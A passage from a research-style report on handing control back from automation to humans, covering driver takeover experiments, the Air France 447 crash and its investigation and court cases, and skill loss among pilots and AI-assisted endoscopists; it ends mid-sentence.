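The model's prediction for Zeeb's experiment is the most impressive, because another team ran the experiment and its conditions were more severe than those in the data the model was based on. Most of the other comparisons involve too few crashes to test the model well. For example, two crashes in 28 takeovers are compatible with a true crash rate of about 2% to 23%.

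Even an experiment without crashes leaves a lot of room for danger. If every takeover has the same independent chance p of ending in a crash, the chance of seeing none in n takeovers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce no crashes 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

That is about 7% for Lorenz's 43 takeovers and about 1.1% for Kerschbaum's 270, though the second figure is probably somewhat higher because each driver went through six takeovers. A driver who had to take over once a month, with a 1% chance of a crash each time, would crash about once every eight years. An experiment of Kerschbaum's size could easily miss a risk that large.

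### Time, traffic and side tasks

Gold and colleagues found that the time budget, the traffic and previous practice most strongly influenced how well people took over. Side tasks, age and the car's lane had much less influence. Weaver and DeLucia (2020) pooled 51 experiments in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* and came close to the opposite conclusion. Side tasks made takeovers worse, especially when they used the same mental resources as driving, but there was only weak evidence that shorter time budgets did. Giving drivers extra information during the takeover had no effect.

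Part of the disagreement may come from the experiments behind Gold's models. He acknowledged that the effect of side tasks could be mixed up with the effect of practice, and that drivers may compensate for a demanding task. His own data also show signs of harm. In an experiment with 48 drivers, those who had been searching for shapes on a screen crashed more often than those who had been doing a memory task, although their takeover times were similar.

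The weak result for time budgets is harder to interpret because Weaver and DeLucia looked at both speed and quality, and extra time tends to make takeovers slower even when it makes them safer. Extra time probably also matters less beyond a certain point. Soares and colleagues cite an experiment by Wan and Wu in which the probability of a crash levelled off near zero for budgets above ten seconds.

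The evidence on traffic is more consistent. Gold tested 72 drivers with 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre around them. In traffic, drivers took over more slowly, braked or swerved harder and crashed more often, but results with 20 vehicles were not significantly worse than with 10. Drivers who swerve without looking can hit a car in the next lane, a risk that doesn't exist on an empty road. Experiments on empty roads may therefore miss the most important failures to understand the situation.

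Soares and colleagues grouped 150 results from the 36 papers by type of simulator, side task and other features. Three of the groups included crash rates. A high-fidelity simulator has a real or mock-up car on a moving platform, while a low-fidelity one may be little more than a gaming wheel, pedals and monitors.

| High-fidelity simulator | Compulsory side task | No side task | Crash rates available | Average crash rate |
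|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of results | 70% | 6% | 10 | 15.4% |
| 89% of results | 51% | 32% | 8 | 1.7% |
| 0% of results | 13% | 53% | 4 | 0% |

Crashes were rarest in the simplest experiments, at 0%, though that figure comes from only four values. Realism alone cannot explain the pattern. The group with the most high-fidelity simulators had an average crash rate of only 1.7%, even though its shorter time budgets should have made crashes more likely than in the group that averaged 15.4%. Differences in side tasks fit the figures better, but the groups also differed in other ways.

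Drivers doing the same task can differ widely in how well they take over. In Zeeb's experiment, the researchers classified drivers by how often and in what way they looked at the road. Those they considered high-risk crashed in 45% of cases, compared with 15% for those they considered low-risk. Wu and colleagues found that side tasks reduced drowsiness in younger drivers without harming their takeovers, but made older drivers' takeovers worse.

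### Awareness and spare capacity

Knowing what is happening on the road may not be enough if the driver has no capacity left to act on it. Liang and colleagues tested this in a 2025 simulator experiment in which 57 people each took over nine times, and they analysed 466 takeovers. The drivers did a memory task while the car drove itself on a motorway with a speed limit of 100 km/h. The car prompted them to take over and change lanes seven seconds before it would have reached a crash ahead.

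The researchers combined questionnaires with eye tracking to measure both situation awareness (how well a driver knows what is around, what it means and what will happen next) and spare capacity (the gap between what a driver can do and what the situation demands). They first predicted each driver's performance from age, experience and driving style, then checked how much adding awareness or capacity improved the predictions.

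| Outcome | Error reduction from adding awareness | Error reduction from adding capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to look at the road | 9.7% | Not significant |
| Takeover time | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Largest steering angle | Not significant | 10.0% |
| Hardest braking | Not significant | 13.1% |
| Minimum time to collision | Not significant | Not significant |

Aware drivers looked up sooner, but drivers with spare capacity controlled the car more smoothly. This fits Gold's view that drivers can make a quick first reaction before they understand the situation.

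However, neither awareness nor capacity improved predictions of the minimum time to collision, the measure closest to an actual crash. Even with capacity included, predictions of the hardest braking were off by about 2.5 metres per second squared on average, so they are little use for judging how hard any one driver will brake. Like the trust ratings on the Gothenburg test track, the capacity ratings were collected after the event, so a bad takeover may have lowered them.

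### How long control takes to settle

A driver who avoids an obstacle after taking back control may still not be driving normally. *Transition to manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014) reports a simulator experiment in which drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control of the steering. A car at 100 km/h covers about a kilometre in that time.

Many takeover experiments stop measuring well before then. Liang and colleagues recorded drivers only until they had changed lanes, after which the drivers gave control back to the car. A driver who cleared the obstacle but drifted out of the lane 20 seconds later would count as a success.

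Simulator studies have linked poorer steering after a takeover to side tasks and longer automated drives. Wandtner and colleagues found that drivers who had been doing a side task held their lane less steadily after taking over. Louw and colleagues found that distracted drivers accounted for 70% of lane departures, which were more common on bends. Bourrelly and colleagues found that drivers reacted later and swerved more sharply after a longer automated drive.

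### Whether simulators exaggerate the danger

Several features of these experiments make drivers look safer than they would be on a road. Practice during the experiment improves both takeover quality and takeover time, and Gold found that drivers improved most over the first few takeovers. Participants also know that the researchers are studying takeovers, and in the 2025 experiment the takeover request came 30 to 60 seconds into every drive. Many studies recruit students or employees who are easy to reach.

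Other features of the experiments exaggerate the danger. Researchers need difficult situations to see any failures, so they often combine a blocked lane with a short time budget. They also usually make the side task compulsory, while a real driver might put the phone away when traffic gets heavy. Only five of the 36 papers that Soares and colleagues reviewed included experiments in which drivers could choose whether to do the side task.

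Real cars can also slow down while the driver is taking over. Gold tested this with 48 drivers, some of whom had automatic braking that began with the takeover request. The braking added up to 1.09 seconds to the five seconds available, and more than two-thirds of the drivers didn't notice it. Fewer drivers crashed in dense traffic when they had automatic braking, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

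Simulator crashes still shouldn't be dismissed as artefacts. On the Gothenburg test track, 28% of drivers crashed a real car into the obstacle, although drivers there got no warning.

The larger problem is that these figures are crash rates per emergency, not per handback. If one handback in 100 were as severe as the one in Zeeb's experiment, and drivers never crashed in the others, a 28% crash rate in emergencies would mean a crash in 0.28% of all handbacks. If one in 10 were that severe, the figure would be 2.8%. Simulator experiments can't show how often handbacks are that severe, because the researchers decide how often an emergency happens. Gold's crash predictions were accurate, but they don't solve this problem either, because he tested them only against other simulator experiments.

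## Air France 447: surprise and failed diagnosis

Unlike the officers of the Royal Majesty and the pilots of Asiana 214, the pilots of Air France 447 knew at once that the automation had stopped doing what they relied on it to do, because the autopilot switched off with an alarm. They took over within seconds, and in less than a minute they had brought an aircraft with working engines and controls to the edge of a stall. It fell into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board.

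Searchers took 22 months to find the wreck, 3,900 metres down. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, then used the flight recorders to reconstruct the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

### A handback that needed little action

The aircraft, an Airbus A330, measures its speed with three pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. The flight was crossing a belt of storms near the equator at 35,000 feet (10,700 metres) when ice crystals probably blocked the probes. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The aircraft's computers compare the three speeds and could no longer determine which was right. The autopilot disconnected at 2 h 10 min 05 s, and the automatic thrust control disconnected soon after.

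The handback also changed how the aircraft responded to its pilots. Computers on the A330 turn sidestick movements into movements of the wings and tail, following rules called control laws. If the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, gets too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover. The normal law limits this angle so that the aircraft can't stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. When the speed readings became unreliable, the computers switched to an "alternate" law without that protection, which left only a warning, a synthetic voice repeating "stall". In cruise, the angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the point where this warning sounds.

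Even so, the situation did not require drastic action. Ice usually blocks a probe for only a minute or two, and the left-hand airspeed reading was wrong for 29 seconds. The BEA simulated the flight with no pilot input and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to one side, with little change in nose angle or altitude. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed told pilots to hold a set nose angle and thrust. A pilot who gently kept the wings level and otherwise left the stick alone would have had time to look up the procedure.

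| Time after handback | Altitude (feet) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 35,000 | Copilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up; stall warning soon sounds twice, briefly |
| 11 s | Climbing | Other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 s | About 37,000 | Left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 s | About 37,500 | Stall warning starts and sounds for 54 s; copilot sets full thrust and keeps pulling |
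| Just over 1 min | About 38,000 | Aircraft reaches its highest point; all three speed displays agree |
| 1 min 37 s | About 35,000 | Captain returns; warning stops seconds later; aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 3 min 27 s | Nearing 10,000 | Copilot flying announces the altitude |
| 4 min 23 s | 0 | Impact |

The climb itself used up much of the speed. An aircraft that gains height h without extra energy slows from speed v₁ to

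$$v_2 = \sqrt{v_1^2 - 2gh}$$

The BEA gives the true speed of an A330 at Mach 0.8 at this altitude as 461 knots (237 metres per second). A climb of 3,000 feet (914 metres) would cut that to about 196 metres per second, a loss of roughly 18%. The displayed speed fell by about a third, to 185 knots, partly because drag grew as the nose rose and partly because the display reads lower in thinner air.

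### What the three pilots understood

The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the handback. The copilot flying the aircraft was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. He noticed that the speed display was wrong, but never said why he was raising the nose. When the stall warning began to sound continuously, he set full thrust, as pilots do when close to a stall at low altitude, and kept pulling back on the stick. Fifty-one seconds later he said, "I have the impression we have speed", cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes, which is how a pilot would respond to flying too fast.

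The BEA infers that he may have taken the noise and shaking for signs of excessive speed. Theory courses teach pilots to fear overspeed as much as a stall, and the failure messages on the cockpit screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum. He may also have believed the aircraft could not stall, which was true until the control law changed.

The other copilot, aged 37, had 6,547 flying hours. He announced the loss of the speed readings and protections, then read out the failure messages in no clear order. He saw from the instruments that the aircraft was climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend. When the nose came down somewhat, he went back to looking for the fault. He switched the flying pilot's display to another source of speed data just as the original one was about to recover, so the display stayed wrong for longer. He then called the captain repeatedly.

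When the captain, who had 10,988 flight hours, returned to the cockpit, the aircraft was near the altitude where he had left it but falling steeply with its nose up. The copilots told him that they had lost control, and the more experienced one said they had "tried everything". By then the stall warning was starting and stopping. Neither copilot had mentioned a stall, and the captain did not either. The BEA considered a diagnosis very difficult for someone who had missed the previous minute and a half.

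The two copilots began with a sensible division of work, one flying and the other dealing with the failure, but each soon worked largely alone. The flying pilot didn't state his target altitude or nose angle, and his colleague told him to descend without giving a target. The captain had also left it unclear who was in charge. He had implicitly chosen the less experienced copilot as his stand-in, but the more experienced one became the leader without anyone saying so. Later the more experienced copilot took control, and the other took it back almost at once without a word. The BEA called this "willing but chaotic cooperation". Air France's training did not prepare two copilots to act as a crew with one standing in for the captain.

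### Startle and surprise

*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes startle from surprise, which are easily confused. Startle is a bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a loud alarm, and it sharply raises stress. Surprise occurs when events don't match what a person expected, and the person must find a new explanation to resolve the mismatch. A slow, quiet failure can surprise pilots without startling them, and a loud bang can startle them even if they knew it was coming.

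Startle could explain the first seconds after the handback on Air France 447. The BEA attributes the copilot's abrupt first pull partly to startle, along with stress and a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude. But it found his continued nose-up inputs much harder to explain, since a reflex does not last for minutes. It suggests, among other possibilities, that he was absorbed in stopping the aircraft from rolling, or that he was still acting, perhaps unconsciously, on his wish, expressed before the handback, to climb out of the cloud. Unresolved surprise fits these later inputs better than startle does, because he kept acting without an explanation that matched what he saw and heard.

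Startle may still have made the alarms harder to process. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* found that stronger startle went with slower responses to a secondary listening task in simulated flights. But the scenarios that startled pilots most were not the ones that slowed them most, probably because the scenarios also differed in workload and manual flying.

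Landman and colleagues tested the effect of surprise on 20 airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours. Each pilot had a briefing on stall recovery, practised eight upsets in a moving simulator, and then went through the same stall twice. The researchers warned the pilot before one of the stalls. Before the other, they said the next part of the session was about spatial illusions, and just as the stall began they asked the pilot to rate any motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles. Half of the pilots had the surprise stall first. The researchers then checked the recorded flight data against four elements of the recommended recovery.

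| Element of the recovery | Pilots who did it, stall expected | Pilots who did it, stall a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the autothrottle before using the controls | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose before making strong roll corrections | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose promptly and for long enough to prevent further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help keep the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

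On average, pilots completed 2.3 of the four elements when they expected the stall and 1.0 when they did not. No pilot did better when surprised. They rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 in the unexpected stall and 1.4 in the expected one. Startle rose less, from 1.2 to 4.3, and anxiety did not change significantly, which suggests that surprise caused most of the drop in performance.

Their average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, but some of that delay came from looking away at the rating scale. A pilot could also fail the second element without pulling the nose up. One failed it by pushing the nose down while correcting a roll hard. All 20 recovered safely, and the average loss of height rose only from 1,508 to 1,693 feet. In this experiment, surprise harmed the pilots' technique much more than the outcome.

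The comparison with Air France 447 is loose. The simulator pilots had practised stalls that day and faced no danger, while the Air France copilots had met stalls only in basic training and one or two simulator sessions at low altitude, where they expected the warning. The simulator pilots also flew alone, so the experiment could not test how surprise affects a crew. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* summarises an earlier study by Casner and colleagues that had similar results. The 18 pilots in that study responded more slowly and followed procedures less well when a stall, wind shear or engine failure came unexpectedly. Landman and colleagues note that the study didn't check whether the pilots were surprised.

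### Thirteen crews who kept control

To learn whether another crew would have done the same, the BEA examined 13 other flights on which an A330 or its sister model, the A340, lost reliable speed indications in cruise. Five airlines supplied the crew reports and recorded data, and four of the flights were Air France's. The autopilot disconnected automatically on all 13 flights.

| What happened | Flights out of 13 |
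|---|---|
| Aircraft stayed within its normal flight limits | 13 |
| Crew later got the autopilot and automatic thrust back | 13 |
| Stall warning sounded | 9 |
| Crew deliberately descended after a stall warning | 5 |
| Crew did not recognise that the airspeed was unreliable | 4 |
| Records show the crew applying the unreliable-airspeed procedure | 0 |

These crews mostly held the cruise attitude or descended, and they stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude except when descending deliberately. But none appears to have set the thrust and nose angle the procedure called for, or switched off the flight directors. Four crews misdiagnosed the problem, including two that concluded the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed.

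Written and spoken accounts from 17 crews, two of whose flights were also among the 13, agree with this. The crews found the situation hard to analyse and rarely used the procedure. Many noticed the stall warning but thought it inconsistent with the rest of what they saw. Their suspicion was reasonable in one sense, because turbulence and the thin margin in cruise accounted for the warnings on the 13 flights, and only one warning followed a distinct movement of the controls.

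Crews therefore typically flew well but diagnosed the problem poorly. This was good enough because they only had to hold the aircraft steady, which worked whether or not they knew what had gone wrong. In the four-step formula, a failure to understand lowers the chance of success only if the right response depends on understanding. The Air France 447 crew shared the common failures, including not using the procedure and disregarding the warning, but unlike the typical crew they made a sustained nose-up input.

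Thirteen flights are too few to show that such an input is rare. By the formula used earlier for experiments without crashes, a 21% chance of losing control would produce 13 safe flights in a row about one time in 20. The true chance is probably lower, since the other crews who gave accounts also landed, but the BEA could not study every known event, and some had too little data. The BEA also describes a near miss that it left out of the 13 because there was no crew report. In November 2003, after ice blocked probes on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, and one held his against the stop. The nose reached 13 degrees up and the stall warning sounded several times. Unlike the Air France crew, they pushed the nose down hard each time, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

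### Crew error or a misleading cockpit

The BEA's summary of the accident is mostly a list of things the crew did or failed to do, from the first control inputs to the missed stall. There is a strong case for blaming their handling, because the aircraft would have stayed near its altitude if the copilot had not changed the pitch, and by the top of the climb all three speed readings were correct and the stall warning was sounding. Poor training is part of this explanation. The BEA's interim note, *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), found that the copilots had received no high-altitude training in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Their simulator session on airspeed also included no failure messages, whereas the real event produced many.

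The argument that the cockpit contributed to the failed diagnosis starts with those messages. The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but the screen showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and no message identifying airspeed as the problem. Several other features could also have misled the crew at different moments.

The flight directors bear most directly on how the stall began. Their steering crossbars disappeared when the airspeed readings failed. They returned automatically when two readings agreed again, but in a mode that aimed for a set rate of climb. Four seconds before the continuous stall warning began, they reappeared with a target climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The BEA thinks the copilot probably tried to follow them, possibly believing they would return him to his cruising altitude. The procedure called for switching them off, but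 he did not, and it seems none of the 13 other crews did either.

The sidesticks made it harder for the second copilot to catch the mistake. They are not linked, so pulling one does not move the other, and at night in cloud he had few other ways to tell what his colleague was doing. But he did see the climb and asked for a descent, so better information about the other stick would have helped him mainly by showing that his colleague was not doing what he had asked.

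The stall warning later became misleading. Below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid to prevent false alarms, so the warning stopped when the aircraft was most deeply stalled. About half a minute later, the copilot pushed the nose down, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action appeared to cause the alarm. This cannot explain the stall, because the warning had already sounded for 54 seconds. It made recovery less likely, though the BEA thought that by then only an exceptionally purposeful crew could perhaps have recovered.

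An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The BEA cites research showing that people under heavy workload can fail to notice alarms, especially rare ones that contradict what they see.

Evidence from other flights favours an explanation that combines the training, the cockpit and the copilot's inputs. Misunderstandings were widespread, so the training and the cockpit had left crews unable to reliably diagnose this failure. Other crews had enough safety margin to avoid an accident anyway, but the copilot's inputs removed that margin.

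### How the criminal case ended

French courts disagreed about whether Air France and Airbus were guilty. Investigating judges closed the case in 2019, but prosecutors appealed and the companies went on trial in 2022, according to razomua.media's *17 years after AF447 disaster*. In April 2023 the lower court acquitted both. It found errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

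On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed that decision and convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court considered the accident preventable if the companies had dealt sooner with known risks, including iced probes and inadequate pilot training. Air France knew about the problem with the probes but delayed replacing them while it waited for Airbus's recommendations, according to razomua.media.

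The word "solely" is hard to reconcile with the BEA's account, in which the copilot's inputs were a necessary step in the crash. But the BEA does not apportion blame, and a court can hold a company responsible for a foreseeable mistake by its pilots. The outcome is the reverse of the Tempe case, where prosecutors charged only the operator. The verdict may not be final, since Airbus said it planned to appeal, according to Al Jazeera's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026).

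## How unused skills fade and what practice restores

Bainbridge inferred in 1983 that people who spend years watching a machine do the work lose the skills they need to take over. Researchers have since tested this on airline pilots and, more recently, on doctors who work with AI. Flying without automation takes several abilities, which fade at different rates. Pilots have to handle the controls steadily, scan the instruments in turn out of habit, and reason about where the aircraft is, what comes next and whether an instrument is wrong.

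### Hand control lasts longer than reasoning

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

Airline pilots, by contrast, fly every week with the automation on. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took away one automatic system after another. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. A copilot employed by the researchers carried out routine requests but gave no advice.

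Hand flying held up fairly well, although only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. While approaching the airport area, pilots strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in 1 of 48 cases with the autopilot on and in 5 of 48 when flying by hand without a flight director. The difference was not statistically significant, but a test with 16 pilots could easily miss a real difference. Pilots flew worst by hand when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 12 of 32 cases.

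Pilots made more errors when they had to navigate by radio beacon without the computer that normally follows the route, or when they had to spot a faulty instrument without the usual warning.

| Task without the automation | Pilots who failed |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Find the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
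| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |
| Hold altitude when the altimeter is wrong | 12 of 16 |
| Hold heading when the heading indicator is wrong | 6 of 16 |

Nearly all the pilots remembered how to work the beacon equipment. Their mistakes came from not checking the chart, not working out where they were and not preparing the next step. Four of them read out an altitude from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

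The researchers also blocked all the speed sensors, a fault similar to the one on Air France 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false speed until the stall warning sounded. Unlike the Air France copilot, 14 of them lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust, and eight went on to trigger the warning between four and 13 times. The test was harder than the real event in one respect, because all the speed displays showed the same wrong speed.

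All but one pilot said aloud that something was wrong in all three instrument failures. Many then did not compare the faulty instrument with a working one, and all five who skipped this check with the altimeter left their assigned altitude. In the four steps of a takeover, these pilots got through noticing but not understanding.

Casner and colleagues suggest that reasoning skills fade when pilots stop following what the automation is doing. About every two minutes, they asked pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings (0.76). With 16 pilots, the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. The correlations could also arise because tired or less careful pilots both daydream more and make more mistakes. Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers,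 so the experiment can't show how much skill they had lost, and the 1971 study is better evidence of decline.

### Recent practice counts for more than experience

In Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand using only the runway's guidance beams ("raw data"), without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or time since flight school did.

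An earlier experiment, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), compared two extreme groups and showed how large the gap can be.

| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pilots | 27 | 30 |
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Outside licensing limits | 7 (26%) | 2 (7%) |

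The numbers outside the limits are small, so the difference could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.07). But the captains' typical deviation from the ideal path was more than twice as large, and that difference was highly significant. The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew the much heavier Airbus A340 rather than the A320, so practice may not explain the whole gap. The 2016 study tested captains and first officers on both fleets, which separates rank from fleet and makes age a less likely explanation.

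These results are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues because Casner's team counted a pilot as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck and colleagues recorded every deviation and applied the stricter limit of the licence test. Pilots may also overrate their skills. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. They performed below the standard for an airline licence, although Haslbeck and colleagues note that they had rated their own skills higher than that.

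### Emergencies that depart from the drill

A pilot who performs poorly in an emergency may never have learned the necessary skill, rather than having lost it. In a study by Casner, Geven and Williams, 18 Boeing 747 pilots all responded correctly to emergencies presented exactly as airlines rehearse them, but did worse when the same emergencies came unexpectedly, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). Geven attributed the difference to drills leaving out the step of recognising an emergency in its many possible forms.

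Petitt (2018), in *Structural Redesign of Pilot Training for Aviation Safety in Automated Aircraft*, likewise argues that pilots' lack of understanding could be a bigger problem than lost flying skill. The 2014 experiment gives this some support. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better on any of the three failures, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar ones. If pilots' difficulty is in recognising a failure, repeating the same drills will not solve it.

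### Doctors who had worked with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how well doctors performed without AI once they had become used to having it. The 19 doctors, at four Polish centres, had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

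In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 examinations without AI (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The two lead researchers told GI & Hepatology News that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors.

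This observational study compared two periods, so something other than AI may have changed between them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, a different mix of patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations. Bias from doctors keeping the AI for difficult patients is less likely, because once AI was in use the centres randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

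The patients' ages are also unlikely to account for the drop. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger patients. For age alone to lower detection by six points, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to fall from, say, half in the first period to about a quarter in the second. The researchers also adjusted for age, though differences they did not measure could still matter. The interval matches a simple calculation that treats every examination as independent. If some of the 19 doctors changed much more than others, the true uncertainty is wider.

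The review found direct evidence of such a loss in only this one study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial, addresses the same question using a measure from Norway's national registry, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds a polyp of at least 5 mm. Because the measures differ, even a matching result would not be an exact replication.

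The Polish doctors knew that the AI was off and had time to look, so the study is evidence about ordinary competence rather than sudden handbacks. It suggests that experts' performance can decline within three months. It is unknown whether the doctors had lost skill at seeing adenomas or had become less thorough in searching, which might be easier to reverse.

### Practising the unexpected

*Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018) tested whether less predictable training helps. Twenty airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures for about 30 minutes in a simulated light propeller aircraft unfamiliar to most of them. Ten knew in advance what would fail and repeated each scenario several times. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and the researchers mixed the order of the failures and varied their timing, the side affected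 and the wind.

All 20 pilots then flew a circuit in which one engine lost most of its power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The uneven thrust pulls the aircraft to one side, and below about 80 knots the controls can't counter full thrust from the good engine. Three pilots in the predictable group made the problem worse by adding thrust at low speed.

| Outcome | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
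|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed elsewhere | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in flight | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

This is a large effect for half an hour of training, and the groups did not differ in a separate test of manual skill. But the benefit did not extend to an unrelated problem. In another surprise test, the displayed speed slowly drifted below the true speed, and pilots in both groups who identified the fault took about two minutes on average. Varied practice taught pilots how thrust, speed and control interact, but apparently not how to diagnose faults in general. Testing also came soon after the practice, so the experiment didn't measure how long the advantage lasts.

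Other training experiments have had weaker or less clear results. *Negative transfer of training* compared ways of practising stall recovery and found mostly trends rather than significant differences. Gillen trained airline crews to manage the moments after a startle and tested them in scenarios that included iced speed probes at high altitude. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, he concluded that targeted training helped and that identifying the problem mattered most for success at high altitude.

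Regular simulator sessions do not by themselves maintain hand-flying skill. Both of Haslbeck's groups, captains and first officers, had four sessions a year. The captains' last two had focused on decision-making, while the first officers had probably practised manual flying, so the content of a session may matter as much as having one.

Scheduled manual flying on ordinary flights is the most direct remedy for fading hand skills, but nobody in these studies assigned pilots to do more of it and measured the result. Of the 16 pilots Casner and colleagues studied, 11 at least sometimes flew by hand while following the flight director, but the researchers doubt that this is enough to maintain instrument scanning. Haslbeck and Hoermann recommend moving pilots between long-haul and short-haul flying more often. For reasoning skills, Casner and colleagues suggest frequent practice on computer-based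 simulators. They also suggest more active monitoring of the automation, but question whether people can keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

### What regulators asked for after Air France 447

The accident and others like it led regulators to change the training airlines must give pilots. Landman and colleagues cite documents from the International Civil Aviation Organization in 2013 and from the American and European regulators in 2015 that were to make training for startle and surprise mandatory. The American regulator, the FAA, also encouraged pilots to fly by hand, although Petitt says international flying offers few opportunities to do so. Airlines may also discourage it. Kathy Abbott, an FAA specialist, told a Flight Safety Foundation audience that policies favouring automation could suggest to pilots that their employer did not trust them to fly.

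Traditional training often stopped at the point of stall, so the FAA asked for simulations of the full stall. Researchers at the University of Toronto trained 15 professional pilots with these simulations, and the pilots recovered equally well from four types of stall, according to AVweb's *Study: Full-Stall Training Pays Off*. The European regulator EASA commissioned a Dutch aerospace laboratory and the airline KLM to develop a simple technique for the first moments of surprise, which Field, Boland and colleagues (2018) describe in *Startle Effect Management*.

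The evidence that such training works comes from simulators, and accident records are unlikely to show soon whether it reduces accidents, because fatal accidents are so rare. Airlines had about 0.14 per million flights over a recent five-year period, according to *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*. At that rate, there would be about 14 fatal accidents in 100 million flights. If training halved that number to about seven, the difference would still be small enough that chance alone could produce it.

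### Whether some loss of skill is worth the price

The same paper puts the rate in 1959 at 40 fatal accidents per million flights, almost 300 times as high. It credits training for the improvement. Panesar and Bhardwaj, in an FAA-sponsored report, instead credit technology and changes to operating procedures, and add that human pilots remain vital. These totals don't show how much of the improvement came from automation.

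We can argue for accepting some loss of skill without knowing exactly how much of the fall in fatal accidents since 1959 is due to automation. Faded skills cannot be causing more than today's total of 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights. If automation produced even 1% of the fall, it prevents about 0.4 per million, almost three times that total. This is a strong reason to keep cockpit automation, but it does little to justify neglecting training, since airlines can still have pilots practise without the automation.

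In colonoscopy the balance is closer. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* analysed 17,604 examinations, and doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of those with AI and 27.3% of those without, a gain of 2.2 points. AI made no significant difference to advanced adenomas. If doctors gain 2.2 points when the AI is on and lose 6.0 when it is off, the clinic comes out ahead only when it uses AI for a share f of examinations such that

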